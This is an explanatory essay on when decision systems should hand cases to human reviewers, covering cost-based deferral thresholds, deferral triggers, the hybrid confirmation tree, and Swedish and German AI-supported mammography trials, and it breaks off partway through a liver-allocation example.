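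Some mistakes do more harm than others. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that people generally consider a false alarm in medicine less harmful than a missed disease. If the penalty is 200 for a missed disease, 20 for a false alarm and 13 for handing the case to a doctor, the system should clear a patient only when the chance of disease is below 6.5%, and report the disease only when it is above 35%. Between those thresholds, a doctor should decide. The penalty for review can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate penalty for each case.

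These calculations all assume that the software's answer is final whenever it gives one. In decision support, a person can still overrule it, so the calculations apply best where people nearly always accept the recommendation.

### Comparing the system with the reviewer

The recruiters' 8% error rate is an average, and they may be wrong about 1% of some kinds of application and 30% of others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the system uses past decisions to learn where people do better than it does. The paper shows that the older approach is a special case of this, in which the person is equally likely to be wrong on every decision.

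In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that when all mistakes are equally serious and review is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right on that case. The rule can easily include a charge for the expert's time. With the costs above, the software should hand a case back only if the recruiter's chance of being right is more than five percentage points higher than its own.

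| Application | Software right | Recruiter right | Cost if software answers | Cost of hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard qualifications | 97% | 95% | 3 | 10 |
| Foreign degree that recruiters know well | 90% | 99% | 10 | 6 |
| Change of career | 70% | 95% | 30 | 10 |
| Incomplete records | 70% | 68% | 30 | 37 |

With a fixed threshold of 87%, the system gets two of these wrong. It keeps the case with the foreign degree, which a recruiter would judge better, and hands over the one with incomplete records, which a recruiter would judge slightly worse. Madras and colleagues give the medical example of a melanoma without pigment, which a system detects badly and a doctor detects even worse. The sepsis system described earlier poses the same difficulty, because doctors were not clearly better than it on complex cases. When a case is hard for both, it may be best to get more information,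 for instance by asking the applicant for the missing records.

Comparing the system with its human reviewers also matters for fairness. Madras and colleagues argue that if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased system should hand over fewer of that group's cases. Their experiments used partly simulated data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

Mozannar and Sontag train the system's answers and its deferral rule together, treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A model too simple to learn every kind of case can then specialize in those that people find hard. Alves and colleagues object that such a system will do worst on the cases it was meant to hand over, which is a problem if half the reviewers are on holiday and the system has to answer those cases itself. They train the two parts separately, which seems safer where staffing varies.

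In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested dividing work between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the eye that are checked for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Splitting the photographs between them reduced the error to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no mistakes on roughly 40% of the photographs, but its error rate was far above its average on a small group that doctors could take over.

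Part of the gain came from giving the photographs left to doctors more readings. If 100 photographs get one reading each and an algorithm grades 60 of them, the same doctors can give the other 40 an average of two and a half readings. The data already contained several doctors' gradings of each photograph, so Raghu and colleagues could calculate the benefit without a new trial. But they tried many ways of dividing the photographs, and a hospital that had to choose one in advance might gain less.

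### Reviewers with limited time

If recruiters have time to review only 20 applications and 50 would benefit from review, the software should hand over the 20 where review is expected to reduce error the most. Raghu and colleagues rank cases this way, by the difference between the expected errors of the human and the algorithm.

Alves and colleagues point out that if several reviewers had unlimited time, the best one would get every case. Their method estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case, then assigns all the cases at once so that nobody exceeds their individual limit. In tests on fraud alerts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The tests used nine simulated fraud analysts, and most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

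Handing back a case can also lengthen the queue for review, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of that queue to the cost of each hand-back. Suppose every waiting case costs 1 per round, and reviewers have an even chance of finishing a case in each round. By the paper's formula, handing back a case adds a queue cost of 2 when nobody is waiting and 10 when four cases are. If a review costs 5, a mistake costs 100 and, as the paper assumes, reviewers are always right, the threshold is about 93% with nobody waiting and 85% with four cases waiting. These figures ignore later arrivals, which the full method takes into account.

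Reviewers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. One of their simulated reviewers starts at 90% accuracy, briefly reaches 100%, and eventually falls to 70%. With the recruitment costs, the threshold for handing a case to this reviewer would rise from 85% to 95% and then fall to 65%. Their system outperformed rules that ignore fatigue, but they tested it only on simulated reviewers, whose tiredness followed a set curve and disappeared overnight.

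*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) says that most deferral rules learn from a fixed set of past decisions, and proposes learning who is good at what during the work instead. This approach suits a recruitment team whose members change, though early cases will go to the wrong people more often than later ones.

### What each trigger detects and misses

Nobody can observe how likely the software or a recruiter is to be right about a particular application. A deferral rule therefore needs a trigger, meaning a warning sign the system can measure.

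| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Two candidates with nearly equal scores | A confident mistake |
| Unfamiliar input | An application that looks unlike any in the training data | A new kind of application that looks familiar to the model |
| Disagreement among models | A candidate whom one model ranks first and another ranks fifth | A mistake that all the models make |
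| Predicted disagreement between AI and people | A type of candidate on whom recruiters usually overrule the software | Whether settling the disagreement would improve the decision |
| Disagreement among people about values | A panel split over experience and potential | A value that nobody mentions |

**Low confidence** is the simplest trigger. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that neural networks tend to give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones. Chow's rule, however, assumes that the probabilities are exact. If the software reports 90% for a group of applications but is right about only 80% of them, it will keep these cases at an average cost of 20 each, when hand-back would have cost 13. Fumera and colleagues, cited in *The Data Replication Method for the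 Classification with Reject Option* (2010), found that Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates were far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer. A firm can also count how often the software was right at each level of reported confidence, provided somebody has checked the answers.

Detecting **unfamiliar inputs** is harder than it sounds. Detectors usually check either whether the model is unsure of its answer or whether its internal summary of the input is far from those of its training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither is the right test. For example, a model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the features the model uses to identify cats.

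Researchers trained a model on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common method for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the model to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two overlapped. Detectors also wrongly flag familiar images that are ambiguous. Larger models, more data and combining models did not remove the problem. These tests used images, but recruitment software could fail in the same way with a new qualification that resembles an old one. Fixed checks, such as sending every application from a country absent from the training data to a human reviewer, would catch some cases that a detector misses.

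**Disagreement among models** can mean that different systems give different answers, or that one system gives different answers when asked the same question several times. If four of five answers match, the system gives that answer with fairly high confidence, and if all five differ, it defers. Saketos and colleagues note that matching answers are often correct, but agreement doesn't guarantee it. Models often share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement is more useful because, when a question has a single answer, at least one of the differing answers must be wrong.

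### Predicted disagreement and the value of asking

A system can use past cases to learn where people tend to disagree with it, and ask for their judgement there. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach against a rule based on how much a human judgement would reduce the expected error. The study applies both to parts of a case. An AI scores ten aspects of a scientific paper, such as clarity and originality, and a person judges only two or three of them. A statistical model combines the AI's scores with the person's judgements to predict the average score that reviewers gave the paper.

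In a simplified form, the value of asking about one aspect is

*value = (effect on the overall score)² × variance in human judgements that the AI's scores cannot predict*

Suppose the AI always rates clarity three points higher than people do. Anyone who knows this can subtract three points, so asking a person adds nothing. Now suppose people's ratings of the evidence vary around the AI's prediction with a standard deviation of two points, and each point changes the overall score by half a point. The value of asking about the evidence is then 0.5² × 2² = 1. If ratings of the bibliography have a standard deviation of three points but each point changes the overall score by only a tenth of a point, the value of asking is 0.1² × 3² = 0.09. A system that chose questions by the size of the disagreement would ask about clarity first, even though the value of asking about it is zero.

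Tan and colleagues used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With two questions per paper, choosing the questions by predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger, on a scale from 1 to 10, than choosing them by the value-based rule. With GPT-5-mini as the AI, predictions from its scores alone were off by about 0.70 points. Adding three well-chosen human judgements reduced the error to 0.48, the same as for predictions from all ten human judgements.

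This study used another language model to extract the "human" judgements from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers questions. The same reviews also supplied the overall scores, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. When the judgements came from one reviewer and the target from the others, judgements on two aspects still gave 86% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten. The value-based rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed checklist of those three would have worked as well, although the rule did identify them from the data.

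The experiment concerns parts of a case, but the same reasoning applies to whole cases. A recruiter who often disagrees with the software may be wrong more often than it is, and in that case handing her those applications would make decisions worse. Raghu and colleagues' ranking avoids this problem because it compares expected errors.

**Disagreement about values** needs different treatment. If panel members accept the same facts about two candidates but differ on whether experience matters more than potential, there may be no right answer to which the software could assign 87% confidence. Members could record their priorities before the meeting, and the software could withhold its ranking when those priorities favor different candidates. This rule would miss any consideration that nobody had listed.

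In Tan and colleagues' data, for example, only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human judgements on it hardly varied and the value-based rule never chose it. The researchers recommend naming such factors in advance and always having a person judge them. This safeguard added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by no more than 0.0071 points, but somebody still has to decide which factors to name.

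### Choosing what to show a person who always decides

In selective disclosure, the human makes every decision and the system chooses only when to show its advice. This is closer to decision support than Chow's rule, because the system's answer never stands on its own. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, base the choice on the value of information, which here means the fall in a person's expected error when the advice appears:

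| Case | Error without advice | Error with advice | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| B | 5% | 9% | −4 points |
| C | 40% | 39% | 1 point |

If the system may advise on only one of these cases, it should choose A. If it advised on whichever case looked hardest, it would choose C, where advice barely helps. It should not advise on B even if it may advise on any number of cases, because its advice would mislead more people than it helped.

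To estimate these values, the researchers needed decisions on the same cases from people who had seen the advice and people who had not. In one task, sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they saw it on every email. When the system selected which emails to advise on, up to a limit of 30%, the estimated accuracy was 81%. A rule based on the model's uncertainty never did better than giving no advice. In a second task, naming objects in blurred or noisy images, advice helped in most cases. Accuracy was 77% without advice, 85% with advice on every image, and 86% when the system could advise on up to 90% of images.

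Those figures come from decisions that people had already made. The researchers then ran two live studies in which 545 participants judged 20 items each. The system chose when to show advice to some participants, while others asked for it themselves, up to a limit. On the images, participants were right 80% of the time when the system chose and 77% when they chose for themselves. On the emails, the difference was not significant (82% and 83%).

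People may trust advice more when they have asked for it. On emails, they followed advice 96% of the time when they had requested it, but 85% when it appeared without a request. Everyone in the live studies had some access to advice, so the studies can't show whether giving advice selectively works better than never giving it or always giving it. They do show that choosing the right cases for advice can fail to help if people ignore the advice.

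### When every source is confidently wrong

Suppose a training college used to test its students properly but now gives everyone a certificate. The new certificate looks like the old one. The recruitment software gives holders a 97% chance of meeting the requirements, and a second model gives a similar estimate. The recruiters would also agree, because they remember good employees from the college.

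None of the triggers fires, because confidence is well above 87%, the certificate looks familiar, the models agree, the software predicts that recruiters will agree too, and nobody is arguing about values. Learning to defer doesn't help either, because the recruiters' past record gives no reason to expect them to do better. The software accepts everyone who holds the certificate, and the mistake can continue for years.

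A system that learns only from the cases it hands over can also make a mistake of this kind permanent. Saketos and colleagues point out that if the first few reviewed cases at some level of confidence happen to be right, the system may stop sending similar ones, and then it has no way to correct an overestimate of its accuracy. Their remedy is to use a deliberately low estimate until enough reviews have come in. By their formula, in a run of 1,000 rounds, ten right answers out of ten count as an accuracy of only 41%, and 100 out of 100 count as 92%. The method assumes that the system's accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same and that reviewers are always right, but the college's change of policy breaks both assumptions.

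The alternative is to send people a random share of the cases that show no disagreement. Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random sample because an AI tends to repeat its errors across cases in a way that individual people do not.

Suppose the sources agree on 900 of 1,000 applications, and 27 of those 900 answers are wrong. If recruiters check a random 5%, or 45 applications, they have about a 75% chance of including at least one mistake. After four batches, the chance is over 99%. The checks cost 225 per batch, while correcting the one or two mistakes in the sample saves only about 135. The checks can save more than they cost if a recruiter traces one mistake to the college and the firm then rechecks everyone with its certificate, because the 27 mistakes together cost 2,700.

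The random checks work only if they bring in new evidence. A recruiter who rereads the certificate will reach the same wrong answer as before, but a short skills test or a call to a former employer could expose the error. Tan and colleagues also advise collecting the human judgement before showing the AI's reasoning. The firm would do well to mix the random checks with applications that the software has deferred, since a recruiter who knows that every source agreed on a case may only glance at it.

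## What people do once a decision is handed back

A deferral rule settles which cases go to people, but it leaves open how those people decide. The rules in the previous section mostly assume that one person decides alone. A firm whose hiring software withholds a recommendation could also involve more people:

| Procedure | How it works | When it should help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | A recruiter judges the case alone | The recruiter knows this kind of case well | Nobody catches the recruiter's mistakes |
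| A second person breaks the tie | When two answers differ, someone who has seen neither judges the case afresh | People make different mistakes | The tie-breaker may share a mistake and confirm it |
| Two people confer | They compare reasons and settle on an answer | Each knows something the other doesn't | The more senior or confident one may prevail |
| A panel deliberates | Several people exchange reasons before deciding | Relevant facts are spread over many people | It takes the most time, and groups often discuss only what everyone already knows |

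A tie-breaker requires one extra judgement, while a half-hour discussion among five people takes two and a half hours of work. The extra time is worthwhile only if talking leads to better decisions than a second independent opinion would.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge every case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently, and that answer is final. The AI never decides a case alone, so the tree doesn't save the first person any work.

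In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues derive its accuracy for questions with two possible answers. If H is the chance that a person is right and A is the chance that the AI is right, then

*accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × H + (1 − H) × A × H*

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one is right and the second person sides with that one. If both are wrong, they agree on the wrong answer, so the second person never sees the case.

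Suppose people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the tree is right 86.3% of the time and needs a second person in 35% of cases, for an average of 1.35 people per case. By the paper's formulas, a majority vote in which a third person judges only when the first two disagree would be right 84.4% of the time and need about 2.4 people per case.

The usual alternative is to show the AI's answer to the first person as advice. In the ten datasets from the first section, people adopted correct contrary advice 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. At those rates, an advised person in this example would be right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

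The figure of 86.3% is too optimistic, however, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. In the same datasets, tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, tie-breakers were right only 47% of the time. Putting those rates into the example reduces the tree's accuracy to about 81.3%:

| First person and AI | Share of cases | Right with advice | Right with tree, independent errors | Right with tree, observed tie-breakers |
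|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 15% | 12% | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Person wrong, AI right | 20% | 6.8% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 78.8% | 86.3% | 81.3% |

Even this may be generous, because the example still assumes that the first person's errors are independent of the AI's.

The observed rates also show when tie-breaking is worse than advice. In a disagreement, the tree picks the right answer 37 percentage points more often than an advised person if the AI is right, but 33 points less often if the AI is wrong. The tree is therefore more accurate overall if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In these datasets, the AI was right in about 62% of them. A firm whose software is weaker than its recruiters could easily fall below 47%, and tie-breaking would then lead to worse decisions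 than advice.

### Evidence from recombined judgements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested the tree on more than 41,000 existing judgements. For each case, they paired people who had judged it without help, treated one of each pair as the first judge and the other as the tie-breaker, and calculated how often the tree would have been right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice.

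The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3, although in four datasets the interval included zero. The tree needed a second person in 20% of cases when experts examined colonoscopy videos, and in 49% when people looked for fake hotel reviews. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The overall gain therefore depends on the AI being right much more often than wrong, and it was right in 77% of cases.

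Nobody in these datasets broke a tie. A real tie-breaker might take more care over a disputed case, or might guess that the AI is usually right and look for reasons to agree with it. In four datasets, different people judged with and without advice, so the researchers also had to infer how often people changed their minds.

The tree also uses more labour, with between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case, while an advised person works alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional person and not from keeping the judgements independent. A stricter test would give the advised group a second person too, for instance by having a colleague review every case in which someone rejected the AI's advice.

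Advised people could also close much of the gap by following more advice. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their willingness to accept advice at all. The observed rates suggest that people are poor at judging advice and also reluctant to accept it. If the person in the example lost this reluctance but judged advice no better, the usual formulas predict that they would accept correct contrary advice about 58% of the time and wrong advice about 42% of the time, and would be right in 80.5% of cases. That is less than a percentage point below the tree with realistic tie-breakers, and it requires no second person. But it may be hard to make people less reluctant, whereas a firm can add a tie-breaker by changing its procedure.

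Explanations from the AI did not remove the tree's advantage. In four of the datasets, some people saw explanations, across 16 conditions, and the tree was more accurate in 11 of them. It was less accurate in three, all involving fake hotel reviews. People who judged those reviews without help were right only 51% of the time, so having a person break ties was little better than chance.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues reanalysed six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrests and geopolitical forecasts. The tree beat a three-person vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The tree does best when people and the AI are about equally accurate. If the AI is much more accurate, the tie-breaker overrules it too often.

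### Choosing the tie-breaker and the AI's errors

An organisation can improve the tree by choosing who breaks ties. Five of the studies in *Beyond AI advice* recorded how each person did with and without advice, which let Berger and colleagues sort people into low, middle and high performers. Low performers did 17 points better with a high-performing tie-breaker than with AI advice. High performers did 2.9 points worse with a low-performing tie-breaker than with advice. Because only a minority of cases reach the tie-breaker, a hospital could reserve that role for a senior doctor without taking much of her time. Many offices instead have a junior screen the files and a senior colleague then approve each one.

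An organisation can also choose which mistakes the AI tends to make. For example, if the AI labels every mole cancerous, the tree sends a patient for tests whenever either of the two doctors suspects cancer, and if it labels every mole harmless, only when both suspect it. Between these extremes, the hospital can adjust how much evidence the AI needs to label a mole cancerous, whereas a majority vote among three doctors has no such setting. Requiring less evidence will catch more cancers but cause more false alarms.

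### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening offers evidence from decisions with real consequences. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists to do this easily. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. Readers also saw the risk score, and for scores of 8 or above they could see marks on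 suspicious areas after first looking without them. A reader could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassessed it and decided jointly. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings and the control group 83,231, a reduction of 44%. Radiologists with AI also detected more cancers, 6.1 per 1,000 women compared with 5.1 without it.

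Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

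The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI procedure would pass if it was no more than 20% worse than double reading, and it passed. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

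Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Together with the number of interval cancers, these percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. That is about 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening and treated later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial can't yet distinguish between these two groups.

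The results are good evidence that a programme can cut its total readings by nearly half without missing noticeably more cancers. They are weaker evidence about why, because the AI set how many people would read each examination and also showed those readers a score and marked suspicious areas. A hospital that adopted only the rule for assigning readers might not get the same results.

### Breast screening in Germany

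Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a different arrangement in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In their study, PRAIM, two radiologists independently read each examination at 12 German screening sites. If either reader found it suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist held a consensus conference. If the suspicion remained, they recalled the woman for further tests. So neither reader alone could clear an examination that the other found suspicious.

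The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's list. It also identified a small number as highly suspicious, but alerted the radiologist only if they had read the images and judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI, and 5.7 when neither did. They recalled slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), a difference that could be due to chance. But most of the additional cancers detected with AI (about 0.6 per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and not statistically significant.

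The late alert seems to have helped. Radiologists saw it in 2,233 examinations they were about to clear, and accepted it in 1,077. The readers and their colleagues recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. That is a lot of cancers for a small number of interruptions, although some of the other readers might have caught the same cancers without the alert. Nobody knows how many of the alerts that radiologists rejected, or that a conference later dismissed, were for women with cancer.

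Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the trial was not randomised. They used the AI more often for examinations that it had tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for the AI's prediction and for which pair of radiologists read the images, and a check with a made-up intervention found little sign of remaining bias. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

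| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| How women entered the AI group | At random | Radiologists chose to use AI |
| Who reads | One radiologist for scores of 1 to 9, two for a score of 10 | Always two |
| Second reader sees first reader's assessment | Yes | No |
| When readers confer | When a reader refers a difficult case | When either reader is suspicious |
| Cancers detected with AI | 29% more | 18% more |
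| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 with AI, 1.76 without | No comparison reported |
| Workload | 44% fewer readings | Two readings as before, but less time on examinations tagged as normal |

Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI. They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. However, the programme would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group despite the tag.

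Neither programme used a confirmation tree, since MASAI's readers saw the AI's score and PRAIM kept a second human reader throughout. Replacing the second reader with AI is closer to such a tree. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with British mammograms and estimated that it would reduce reading time by 32% and increase detection by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new images differed from the old ones and they had to reset its threshold. A tree calibrated on last year's cases could likewise call in the second person too seldom or too often. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, more cautious approach that kept both human readers and used AI afterwards to flag cases for another review.

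### Whether conferring beats tie-breaking

Neither screening study compared a consensus conference with an independent third reader, so they can't show which makes better decisions. In principle, the answer depends on how often the person who is right persuades the others.

Suppose a recruiter disagrees with the AI, and a second recruiter judges the application independently. If the second recruiter agrees with the first, they have nothing to argue about, so conferring should lead to the same decision as tie-breaking. If the second recruiter sides with the AI, tie-breaking adopts the AI's answer, while conferring gives the first recruiter a chance to change the second one's mind. In the earlier example with observed tie-breakers, the second recruiter sides with the AI in about 22 of every 100 cases, and the AI's answer is right in 14 of those, or 64%. Conferring does better only if the recruiters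 settle on the right answer more often than that.

That should be possible when one of them can prove the point. If the first recruiter noticed that a certificate had expired, she can show it to her colleague. It is less likely when each has only an impression of the applicant, because the more confident or senior recruiter may get his way even if he is wrong.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared discussion with voting in a small test. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. Twenty-two students worked alone with the AI, and the rest worked in six teams of four. Every student first answered privately and rated their confidence. Some teams then discussed each puzzle for a minute before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer first and had two minutes to discuss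 it.

Students working alone with the AI ended up right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for teams that talked first and 79% for teams that saw the AI's answer first. Neither kind of team was significantly more accurate than the AI, which was right 68% of the time.

The teams that talked first give the most useful comparison, because the researchers could calculate what a vote of the same members would have produced. A vote weighted by confidence would have been wrong on 38 of 76 answers. Discussion reduced the number of wrong answers to 32, and the AI's advice then reduced it to 19.

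Six errors among a few teams is weak evidence that discussion helps. The extra minute alone may have helped, since the students could have used it to check their own reasoning. Logic puzzles also favour discussion, because a person who has found the rule can demonstrate it to the others. No group in the study brought in a fresh tie-breaker, which is different from a vote among four people who have all seen the puzzle.

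People have a stronger reason to confer when they hold different facts, as in a hidden profile, although they may not mention those facts when they meet. It would help if each interviewer wrote down a judgement and the main facts behind it before the meeting. The chair could then send cases with no new facts to a tie-breaker and keep the meeting for the rest.

People who disagree can also agree on how to find out who is right. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design a test together and settle in advance what each possible result would mean. Two recruiters who disagree about an applicant could do this by choosing a work-sample test and a pass mark before the applicant takes it. Researchers tried an AI-assisted version in 2026, but they had no comparison group, so the trial can't show whether people would have done as well without the AI.

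### What to tell the reviewer

A reviewer who receives a case may want to know why the system handed it back. The system could give no reason, report only that it has deferred, explain what triggered the deferral, or reveal the answer it would have given. Revealing the answer turns the hand-back into ordinary advice again, and the reviewer may follow a prediction that the system treated as unreliable.

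Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested some of these options in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using conservation data. They varied whether people learned that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People judged more accurately when they learned of the deferral but did not see the prediction, possibly because the notice warned them of a hard case without suggesting an answer. The study predates current AI systems, and doctors or hiring panels may respond differently from people sorting images, but the result fits the other evidence for judging before seeing advice.

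MASAI gave its readers much more information. They saw the risk score for every examination and were told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This may have prevented some missed cancers, but it also makes the readers' agreement with the AI poor evidence that the AI was right. In PRAIM, radiologists saw a normal tag before they read an examination, but learned of a suspicious one only after reaching their own judgement. That order makes some sense for suspicious cases, because the alert adds to the radiologist's own search instead of replacing it. But a radiologist who sees a normal tag first may expect to find nothing and look less carefully.

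If a senior recruiter breaks ties and sees only disputed applications, she knows that a colleague and the software disagreed about each one, even if nobody explains the case. When there are only two possible answers, this doesn't tell her which is right, so it shouldn't bias her much, but it could tempt her to guess which answer came from the software. The firm can make guessing harder by mixing in some applications on which her colleague and the software agreed. These would also serve as the random checks described in the previous section.

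The most useful explanation for handing a decision back probably directs attention without suggesting an answer. If a recruiter is told that an applicant's qualification is not in the training data, she has something to look up. A confidence score of 62% gives her little to check and leaves her wondering which answer the software favoured. After she records her own judgement, the firm can show her the software's answer and her colleague's reasons, and ask whether either contains a fact she missed.

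## Reasons to hand back a decision that do not depend on accuracy

So far, the reason for handing a decision back has been that people might get it right more often. Another reason is legitimacy, which here means that the people affected by a decision have good grounds to accept it even if they dislike the result. Legitimacy might require a hiring panel to talk before it sees a ranking, even if the software makes no factual mistakes. The argument goes like this:

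1. Some decisions have no agreed standard of correctness.
2. People who are bound by a decision should get reasons for it and a chance to contest it.
3. A recommendation influences discussion even when nobody has to follow it.
4. So when a decision has no agreed standard, people should deliberate before they see a recommendation.

Selective college admissions decisions have no agreed standard. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) explains that admissions officers have to put together a class that meets several competing goals. A model can predict whom the university would have admitted in the past, but past officers may have balanced those goals badly.

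The duty to give reasons does not by itself rule out starting from a recommendation. A firm could send each rejected applicant a list of the factors that lowered her score and let her appeal to a person. The argument for handing the decision back also depends on the stated reasons being the ones that led to the decision. If a panel starts from a ranking and then looks for points in favour of the top name, its stated reasons may have had little to do with the choice, and an applicant who refutes them will probably still be rejected.

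### How far advice influences experts

Experiments have found that recommendations influence people to different degrees. The résumé screeners followed biased advice closely, and AI facilitators that recommended nothing still changed how groups divided donations. Experts doing their usual jobs seem harder to influence.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran their experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy and chose at random which model's score to show. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average. Officers admitted 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

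The researchers conclude that it hardly mattered which score the officers saw. But because the university admitted so few people, the result is less precise than the size of the study suggests. A rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 1.1, which would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. Every application came with a score, so the experiment can't show whether having one changed what officers looked for or talked about.

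In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of child welfare caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones, but were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that the algorithm relied too heavily on past records and lacked context. So the scores entered the discussion, but the caseworkers could still give their own reasons.

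Advice therefore influences discussion in some workplaces but may not in others. An organisation could test this by withholding the AI's recommendation in a random share of cases and comparing what people discuss with and without it.

### A donated liver and a mammogram

The argument is strongest when people can agree on the facts but not on priorities. Imagine that a donated liver would suit three patients, and that software can predict how each would do with and without it:

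| Patient | Chance of dying within three months without it | Extra years of life with it | Time on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
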